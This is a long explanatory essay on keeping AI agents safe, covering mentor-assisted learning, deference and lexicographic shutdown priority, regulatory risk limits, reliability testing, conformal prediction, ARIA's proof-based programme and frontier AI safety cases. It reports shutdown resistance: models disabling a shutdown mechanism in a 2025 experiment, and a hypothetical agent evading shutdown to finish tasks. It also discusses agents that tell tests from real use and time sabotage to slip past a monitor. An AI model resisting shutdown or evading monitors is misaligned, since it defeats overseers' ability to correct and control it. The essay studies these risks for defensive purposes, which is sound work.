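Both results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. They also assume realizability, meaning that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's actual policy. Lists long enough to make this plausible are far too long for any computer to work through. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal to approximate, and say it is practical only when the class of models is very simple.

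### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent without Bayesian beliefs. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

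Suppose a mentor has a 99.999% chance of surviving each round and an agent has a 99.99% chance. Their average payoffs per round differ by only 0.00009. But over 1,000 rounds, the mentor survives with probability 99.0% and the agent with probability 90.5%, so the agent's regret is 0.085. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as runs get longer, whereas the standard goal in learning theory is only for the average regret per round to approach zero.

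The agent never observes its payoffs. A surgical robot that completes an operation safely can't tell whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, and it must apply them to cases it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in another situation, it loses at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. For instance, if *L* is 0.1 per millimetre, a robot that treats a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray as the mentor would treat a 3.0 mm spot adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe.

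Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their construction places situations on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one does not help the agent predict the safe action in the next section. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges.

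With 10,000 sections and *L* = 1, a wrong action adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Suppose the agent acts for a million rounds and asks for help 1,000 times. At least 90% of the sections contain no request for help, so the agent has to guess in them and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of those rounds is about 1 in 77,000.

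### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

The agent can avoid this result if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose the robot knows that the mentor operates on every spot above a certain size, but doesn't know the size. The robot can then learn about many other cases from each answer. One measure of a class's complexity is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations in which policies from the class can produce every combination of two actions. For size thresholds, the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold makes the robot operate on the smaller of two spots and leave the larger. For the class in the impossibility proof, it equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as runs get longer.

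Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in one place. (A stricter measure of complexity removes the need for the second condition.) The algorithm has two parts:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class. It asks the mentor in a random sample of rounds and reduces the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong answer. In other rounds it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends.
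2. Before taking that action, the agent looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks again.

The first part limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the second limits how much harm each departure can cause. Suppose one number describes each situation and the run lasts a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes and asks for help about 100,000 times. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most about 0.01.

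The total risk is lower for longer runs because the designer sets a stricter threshold for them. In this example the agent accepts a difference of 0.01 between situations for a run of 1,000 rounds, but only 0.0001 for a run of a million. Within a single run, the risk still accumulates with each round.

The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it needs a reliable measure of similarity. If the danger jumps once a spot exceeds 3 mm, an agent that compares only sizes will mistake 3.0 mm and 3.1 mm spots for similar cases and apply the wrong advice without asking.

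### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent is judged in the same situations as the mentor, and it only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper uses a Markov decision process in which some actions are irreversible, nobody resets the agent, and the agent must also earn reward. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state and follows its own path. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows with every remaining step.

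They build the new learner from a standard algorithm that sees the correct answer after every round, which they adapt to see the answer only in a random sample of rounds. They then add the check for unfamiliar situations, which gives a learner that avoids catastrophe. Finally, they prove that any learner with this guarantee also earns nearly as much as the mentor, without further changes. Over *T* steps, its shortfall in reward is at most *T* + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe model, with regret measured by adding payoffs instead of multiplying them. For example, a regret of 0.01 over 10,000 steps means a shortfall of at most about 100 units, or 0.01 per step.

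This last result is surprising because avoiding catastrophe in one particular environment doesn't usually bring high reward, since an agent could do it by doing nothing. The proof works because the learner never sees its payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption. Some of these functions represent the chance of moving to a particular group of states. The agent must therefore reach good states almost as often as the mentor does, and once there it mostly acts as the mentor would.

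Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. When it takes many numbers to describe a state, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. Over a million steps, and again ignoring constants, the agent asks for help on about 3% of steps if one number is enough, 18% with three, and 53% with ten. The agent also needs to measure similarity perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is still an open problem. Recorded examples from the mentor could reduce the number of questions.

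### When an unsure agent gains by deferring

Instead of having a mentor show it what to do, the agent can propose a plan and let a person approve or reject it. This makes sense when the agent is unsure what the person wants. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse this as a game in which the agent's only aim is to do what is best for the person. The agent can carry out the plan, do nothing, or defer to the person.

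Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 50 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −60, while doing nothing is worth 0. Carrying out the plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60, or 6. If the person always knows which option is better for them, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 50, or 30, because they will reject the plan when it is bad. If they choose wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is still worth 19.2. Deferring is better than acting as long as the person's error rate is below about 44%.

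A more confident agent has less to gain from deferring. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 44.5 and deferring to a perfect judge is worth 47.5. It should then defer only if the person errs less than about 6% of the time, and it shouldn't defer even to a perfect judge if asking lowers the payoff by 4 units. An agent that is certain the plan is good expects to gain nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and to lose by deferring to anyone else, even if its certainty is mistaken.

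Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this pattern earlier, in a simpler version of the game. Benavoli and colleagues proved it for an agent that learns a person's preferences from their choices, and ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent saw 30 noisy choices. Agents that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, even when they only approximated it, while an agent that kept only its best estimate of the preferences never did.

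How designers collect people's choices also matters. Someone might care about both cost and reliability without a fixed rate of exchange between them. If forced to choose between two plans every time, they may pick the cheaper one one day and the more reliable one the next. The agent treats this inconsistency as error, so it has less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by forcing such choices. They propose letting people say they can't compare two options, and having the agent learn several utility functions instead of one. The agent then compares plans using rules like maximality and E-admissibility. They expect such an agent to defer more often, because several functions are harder to learn than one.

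### Giving some harms absolute priority

An agent should follow some instructions however much it could gain by ignoring them. Suppose a designer gives an agent a bonus of 100 for shutting down when told to, and each task it completes is worth 10. If the agent could finish 11 more tasks by evading the shutdown, it would do so. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks required. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because all plans that earn it have the same infinite value and the agent can't choose among them.

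Benavoli and colleagues recommend a *lexicographic* utility, under which the agent first compares two plans by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers their task value only if they tie. No number of completed tasks can then make up for evading a shutdown. (Mathematicians call such preferences non-Archimedean.) The priority has to depend on the instruction, so that the agent stays on when told to and doesn't cause its own shutdown. They would build this rule in, because the agent might not learn it from examples. If the examples omit the person's instruction and most favour shutting down, the agent will learn to prefer shutdown in general.

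Absolute priority works less well when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an agent that gives "do not kill" absolute priority may refuse to fetch a coffee by car. If it compares risks of death first, it will also sacrifice any other goal to reduce a risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. Two real plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so its other goals would have practically no influence on its choice. One remedy is to give priority to keeping the risk below a stated limit, and let the agent use its other goals to choose among the plans that meet it.

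The instruction to shut down largely avoids this problem because compliance is easy to define and engineers can prepare for the consequences. Benavoli and colleagues compare shutting down the agent to switching off an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe if a qualified pilot is ready to take over.

### Tests on language models

Current language models don't reliably give shutdown instructions this priority. Benavoli and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who warned models that starting the next task would lead to a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over user messages.

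Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested a simpler skill in *AbstentionBench* (2025), which measures whether models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, are missing details or rest on false premises. Across 20 models, larger ones were little better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

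These models are now more than a year old, and declining to answer a question is easier than stopping halfway through a task to ask for help. Still, the results point to a weakness in the methods above. They all need the agent to notice when it doesn't know something, and a model that confidently fills in a missing detail is unlikely to ask about it.

### Mentors who err, answer late or miss the danger

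The guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, an agent with no regret has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues conclude that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. A mentor who is safe but mediocre is less of a problem. In a 2019 result that the 2025 paper describes, Vanessa Kosoy showed that an agent can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Her result requires finite numbers of states and possible models.

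All these models also assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres if its driver takes five seconds to respond to a request for help. The agent therefore has to ask early enough to do something safe while it waits, such as slowing down. In some situations, there is no safe way to wait. The number of questions can also be a problem. An agent that asks for help on 18% of a million steps needs 180,000 answers, and a tired mentor makes more mistakes.

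Some designs depend more than others on the mentor recognising danger. In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the person judges the agent's plan. If the plan is too complicated for them to see its harm and they approve everything, deferring gives the same result as acting alone. Cohen and Hutter raise a similar concern about relying on a mentor to step in when the agent is about to go wrong. They note that we might still trust the same mentor not to cause a disaster, because a person is unlikely to stumble on a long, intricate sequence of harmful actions.

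Their agent takes advantage of this by asking the mentor to choose the action instead of asking for approval. The mentor doesn't have to understand what the agent was planning or why it might be dangerous. But the agent has to ask in time, and it won't if a dangerous situation looks like one it already knows.

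## Setting an acceptable risk and showing that a system meets it

A designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable before telling an agent to keep its risk below a limit or looking for a mentor who is almost always safe. Regulators of nuclear power, chemical plants and aircraft have set numerical limits on risk for decades. Their limits rest partly on evidence about what engineers can achieve and partly on judgements about which harms people should have to accept.

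### Tolerable risk in Britain

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions. According to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, some risks are unacceptable, some are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). HSE first defined the regions for nuclear power stations, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* applied them more generally.

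The usual boundaries are set in terms of one person's chance of dying in a year. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and the lower limit is 1 in a million for both.

Between these limits, a company must take any precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a plant has 50 workers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, and a new alarm would halve that chance. Over 20 years the alarm would prevent 0.05 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. A plant using an ordinary cost-benefit test would not buy the alarm at any higher price. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the plant has to buy it at any price up to £300,000.

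The value of a death prevented and the factor of three are clearly value judgements, but the limits involve value judgements too. HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk in the most dangerous jobs of the time, such as mining and deep-sea fishing. The figure therefore reflects the risk that society already tolerated, and it is lenient for industries that can easily do better. Letting workers face ten times as much risk as the public also assumes that they chose the job and benefit from it. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that society may want tighter control of risks that offend its sense of fairness, and of threats that people do not understand.

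A limit on individual risk also ignores how many people would die together. In a country of 60 million, an individual risk of 1 in a million a year could mean 60 separate deaths each year or a 1 in a million chance each year of one event that kills everybody. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, so anyone who thinks the second risk is worse needs a separate limit for large accidents.

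### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators set a different limit for each severity of failure. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these upper limits for large aircraft.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
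| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours and that about a tenth of them resulted from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that system faults should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the allowed risk. European regulators later acknowledged in *AMJ 25.1309* that the figure of 100 was arbitrary.

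The limit was based on the accident rate at the time, and it is the same for an accident that kills two people as for one that kills 500. It also depends on how engineers count failure conditions. If they split one into ten and give each the full allowance, they allow ten times the risk.

Even a limit this low does not rule out accidents in a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that time, but 100 such conditions would cause nine accidents on average.

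The FAA does not treat these numbers as targets for accident rates or accept a calculation alone as proof of safety. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks it is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the figures because aircraft designed under the combined rules have had an acceptable safety record, though that record is evidence for the whole approach rather than for the figures alone.

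### Chance constraints

An agent can use a limit of this kind as a *chance constraint*, which sets a maximum probability α of breaking some condition. If *L*(*a*) is the loss from act *a* and *m* is the largest acceptable loss, the agent considers only acts for which *P*(*L*(*a*) ≤ *m*) ≥ 1 − α, then chooses among them using its other goals.

Suppose the grid agent must keep the chance of a blackout at or below 1% a night. A storm causes a blackout with probability 5% if the agent runs without reserve, 0.5% if it buys reserve and 0.1% if it sheds load. The probability of a storm is between 0.1 and 0.4, so running without reserve carries a risk of between 0.5% and 2%. An agent that requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in its credal set will not run without reserve. Buying reserve and shedding load carry risks of at most 0.2% and 0.04%, so both are allowed, and the agent buys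 reserve because that is worth more than shedding load.

The designer must also say what period the limit covers. A risk of 0.2% a night adds up to a 52% chance of at least one blackout in a year. To keep the annual risk to 1%, the agent would need a nightly limit of about 1 in 36,000, and even shedding load is riskier than that. The designer then has to decide whether the agent should take the least risky act or ask for help.

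Like value at risk, a chance constraint accounts for how often losses exceed the limit but not how large they are. A designer who also cares about the size of those losses can add a cap on CVaR.

### What testing can show

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and it completes *n* independent trials without a failure. The probability of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, because any higher value would make the record even less likely. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, since ln 0.05 is about −3. This gives the limit of about 0.3% for the new type of plane that had flown 1,000 times without a crash.

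To bound the failure rate at one in a billion per hour, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. One aircraft flying nonstop would take about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 342 years. A system that exactly met the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 95% chance, a system would have to be about 58 times safer than the limit.

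Engineers can demonstrate a lower risk by testing parts separately. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and crashes only if both fail in the same hour. To show that each fails at most once in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer needs 300,000 test hours without a failure, which 100 test units can complete in about four months. If failures are independent, the probability that both computers fail in the same hour is at most 1 in 10 billion.

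But if one in every 1,000 failures has a cause that disables both computers, the probability rises to 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. Testing each computer alone cannot reveal this. The FAA warns that the independence assumed in a calculation may not exist in practice, and asks manufacturers to look separately for shared causes such as fire, design errors and maintenance mistakes.

All these bounds hold only if test conditions match real use and the system stays the same. A software update can therefore make earlier trials irrelevant unless engineers can show that the update did not affect the risk.

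### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how carefully its developers worked. A standard Bayesian analysis needs a full prior over the possible failure rates to combine this knowledge with the test results. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor instead states only a few beliefs, which define a credal set of priors, then updates every prior in the set on the test results and reports the worst answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for a general version of this problem.

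Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system is fault-free and says nothing about its failure rate if it has a fault. The system then handles 1,000 demands without failing. Let *x* be the failure rate of a faulty system. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure on the next demand is

0.1*x*(1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰].

The worst value of *x* is about 0.00104, because the tests would almost certainly have exposed a fault with a large *x*, and a fault with a tiny *x* would be unlikely to make the next demand fail. A system with a failure rate of 0.00104 would pass all 1,000 tests 35% of the time, so passing them lowers the probability that the system is faulty from 10% to 3.8%. The probability that the next demand fails is then 3.8% times 0.00104, or about 4 in 100,000. No other prior with the same 90% belief gives a higher figure.

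This figure is far below the 0.3% bound from testing alone, but it is the probability of a failure on the next demand, whereas the bound is a confidence limit on the failure rate. Most of the improvement comes from the assessor's initial confidence.

| Initial confidence that the system is fault-free | Highest probability of failure after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 28 in 100,000 |
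| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 0.37 in 100,000 |

The top row is belief inertia again. An assessor who rules nothing out can't learn anything from the tests.

Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. When the claim covers the next 1,000 demands instead of only the next one, the worst failure rate is about 0.00072, and the chance of at least one failure is 2.6%. An assessor who reused the prior for the single-demand claim would report 2.4%, which is too low. Salako and Muhammad also point out that small departures from independence between demands can change the results significantly. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops a version in which the assessor can include doubts about independence.

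The method suits irreversible failures, because operators hope never to see one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses it for robots whose records contain only runs without a catastrophe. But a single failure in the 1,000 demands would prove that the system was not fault-free, and with no other stated beliefs the bound would jump to 1.

### Where the 90% comes from

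An assessor might base the 90% on successful use of the software elsewhere, mathematical analysis of its code, or the quality of its development, but would still have to judge what number that evidence supports. The assessor could check that judgment against earlier systems from the same developers. If 29 comparable systems were all fault-free, the assessor could be 95% confident that the developers' success rate was at least 90%. However, a system that has never failed may still contain a fault, so the assessor can rarely be sure that any of the 29 is fault-free.

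It is even harder to justify calling a trained neural network fault-free, since its developers usually can't specify the right output for every input. The assessor can instead claim 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million, which raises the bound after 1,000 demands without a failure only from 3.9 to 4.0 in 100,000. But the assessor still needs grounds for that confidence, and a new kind of system has few comparable predecessors.

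### Prediction sets from past errors

*Conformal prediction* needs no prior and works with any predictor, however poor. It gives a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, instead of estimating a failure rate. For example, the grid agent could forecast a set of values for electricity demand and accept a 5% chance that the true demand will be outside it.

1. The agent takes 99 past cases that it did not use to build the forecaster.
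2. It gives each case a score for how wrong the forecast was, such as the difference between forecast and actual demand.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest. Suppose this is 40 megawatts.
4. For a new case, it includes every outcome with a score of at most 40. If the forecast is 500 megawatts, the set runs from 460 to 540.

The method requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true demand exactly when the new score is among the 95 smallest, which happens with probability 95%. This guarantee holds even if the forecaster is bad, though a better forecaster makes the set smaller.

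The 95% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases. With 99 scores per sample, about one sample in ten will give a threshold that covers less than 92% of future cases. A smaller error rate also requires a larger sample. To exclude anything, the agent needs at least 19 scores for a 5% error rate and almost a billion for an error rate of one in a billion.

### Choosing with a prediction set

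*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) connects these sets to a chance constraint. For each case *x*, the agent chooses an act *a*(*x*) and states a lower bound ν(*x*) on the utility it will get. The bound must hold in at least a fraction 1 − α of cases, and the agent makes the average bound as high as it can within that limit.

They prove that the agent can always reach the best result by choosing the right prediction sets and then applying maximin within each one. If a set contains the true outcome 95% of the time, the agent does at least as well as the worst case in the set at least 95% of the time. Conversely, suppose the agent already has a policy that sets a minimum utility for each decision and achieves it 95% of the time. The agent can put into each set all the outcomes for which the policy achieves that minimum. These sets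 also contain the true outcome 95% of the time, and maximin within them gives a minimum at least as high as the original policy's.

On a night when the grid agent's set contains only "calm", it runs without reserve and guarantees 120. When the set contains both "calm" and "storm", it sheds load and guarantees 30. Maximin is less extreme here than for the traveller who never flies, because the agent has already excluded some unlikely outcomes. Like any chance constraint, though, the guarantee does not account for how bad the excluded outcomes could be.

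The agent also has to decide how to spread its 5% allowance for error across cases. It gains most by taking more risk where excluding an unlikely outcome lets it promise a much better result. Kiyani and colleagues use a predictor's estimated probabilities to find these cases, then adjust the sets on held-out data so that the overall guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor.

This can concentrate the risk in one act. Suppose the grid agent sheds load on 80% of nights and always gets the promised payoff of 30 on those nights. On the other 20% it runs without reserve, and a storm comes on a quarter of those nights. The agent breaks its promise on only 5% of all nights, but on 25% of the nights when it runs without reserve.

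*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the error rate to stay within the limit for each act separately. The grid agent could then run without reserve only if storms came on at most 5% of the nights it did so. This is harder to achieve because changing the prediction sets also changes the nights on which the agent picks each act. Good sets still lead to a policy that meets the limits, but a better policy may exist that no such sets produce. In tests on two real datasets, including one on medical diagnosis, the method had much lower error rates for individual acts than earlier methods, and competitive utility.

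Even this guarantee holds only on average over all the cases in which the agent picks a given act. With finite data and no further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case.

### When conditions change

Exchangeability fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Suppose the grid agent calibrates its forecaster on summer data, which give no sign that its errors will double in size in winter. If the errors are normally distributed, sets that contained the true demand 95% of the time in summer will contain it only about 67% of the time in winter.

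An agent can correct for some changes. If it knows that cold days have become three times as common but that its errors on those days have not changed, it can give cold days more weight in the calibration data. This doesn't help if the data include no comparable days, or if the relation between temperature and demand has changed.

The agent's choices can also change the cases it meets. Customers may change their habits in response to how it runs the grid, and an attacker may look for inputs that it handles badly. Tests and conservative Bayesian inference both treat the future as more trials of the same kind, so neither accounts for these changes.

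### Proofs about a model of the world

A mathematical proof can cover untested situations, as long as the model includes them. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to make such proofs practical for AI systems. Its researchers use a *world model* to describe how the controller's surroundings behave and a *specification* to define acceptable behaviour. A *proof certificate* is an easily checked argument that the controller meets the specification in that model.

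One kind of certificate is a function *V* that assigns a danger score to each state. The score is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches an unsafe state, the expected score never increases under the controller. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting score. If the chance were higher, the average score would eventually exceed its starting value.

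Suppose a controller manages a backup battery that starts with five units of charge and is unsafe at zero. In the model, the battery gains one unit each hour with probability 0.9 and loses one with probability 0.1. With *k* units left, let *V* = (1/9)ᵏ. The expected value of *V* after an hour is 0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1/9)ᵏ, so *V* doesn't increase on average. The chance that the battery ever runs out is therefore at most (1/9)⁵, or 1 in 59,049.

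If the true chance of losing a unit is 0.2, that bound is wrong. The designer can allow for this by using *V* = (1/4)ᵏ, whose expected value doesn't increase for any loss probability up to 0.2, even if the probability changes every hour. The bound is then 1 in 1,024, about 58 times higher, but it holds for every model that keeps the loss probability within that limit.

The set still lets the battery charge without limit, so the proof, though correct, does not apply to a real battery. A battery that holds at most five units is certain to run out eventually. With a loss probability of 0.1, this takes about nine and a half years on average.

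### ARIA's revised plan

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann wants a modelling language that can describe software, physical processes and neural networks together, with both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. A specification might cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. AI systems would search for certificates proving that a system meets the specification, and a small, trusted program would check them. People would not need to trust the AI that found a certificate, since a wrong one would fail the check.

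They would still need to trust the model and the specification. Ammann describes guarantees for planning tools as "relative to a formal model", and expects people to audit mainly specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proofs. She also proposes monitoring whether observations still fit the model while the system runs, and having a backup controller that can take over if needed. For the battery, monitoring would reveal the capacity limit as soon as charging stopped at five units. It would give less warning of a rare event that the model omits and that causes harm the first time it happens.

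Proofs have worked best for software, where the program itself supplies most of the model. Ammann cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which engineers have proved correct. In US military research, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. These proofs still depend on assumptions about the hardware. Weather, human behaviour and biology are much harder to model. Appel and Kosoy argue that no agent can hold an exact description of the physical world, and their argument applies to designers too. The programme has funded Kosoy's work on learning theory, in which a hypothesis can be true without being complete. A proof that covers every environment allowed by such a hypothesis holds as long as the hypothesis is true.

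In 2024, ARIA planned to demonstrate AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By 2026, AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, and timely international agreement had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building proof tools, and made cybersecurity its first application. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann treats choosing an acceptable risk as unfinished social research, because a proof can show that a system meets a risk limit but not that the people affected would accept that limit.

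### Numbers in safety cases for frontier AI

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has no agreed risk limit like aviation's one in a billion. Ammann hopes regulators will one day accept safety cases that contain proofs, but says more work is needed to show outsiders that a proof applies to the system actually in use. As of 2026, the methods in this section can quantify parts of a safety case for frontier AI, but they can't produce a defensible estimate of the total risk of catastrophe.

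Suppose a developer gives an AI agent 10,000 test tasks and sees no attempt at sabotage. The upper bound is 3 attempts in 10,000 tasks. If the agent handles a million tasks a day, that would allow 300 attempts a day. The bound assumes that the agent behaves in use as it did in the tests, and it might not if it can tell tests from real use.

The developer can add a monitor and test it separately. If the monitor catches all 300 sabotage attempts that testers stage, its miss rate is at most about 1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives at most about 3 undetected attempts per million tasks, or about 3 a day. But this calculation assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones. An agent that can predict what the monitor will miss might attempt sabotage only when it expects to go undetected, so the two safeguards could fail together, like the two flight computers with a shared fault.

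Conservative Bayesian inference could lower the figure if the developer had good reason to be 90% confident that the agent would never attempt sabotage. To justify that confidence, the developer would need evidence from comparable agents whose behaviour in use is well understood, but each new generation of models may differ from the last in important ways.
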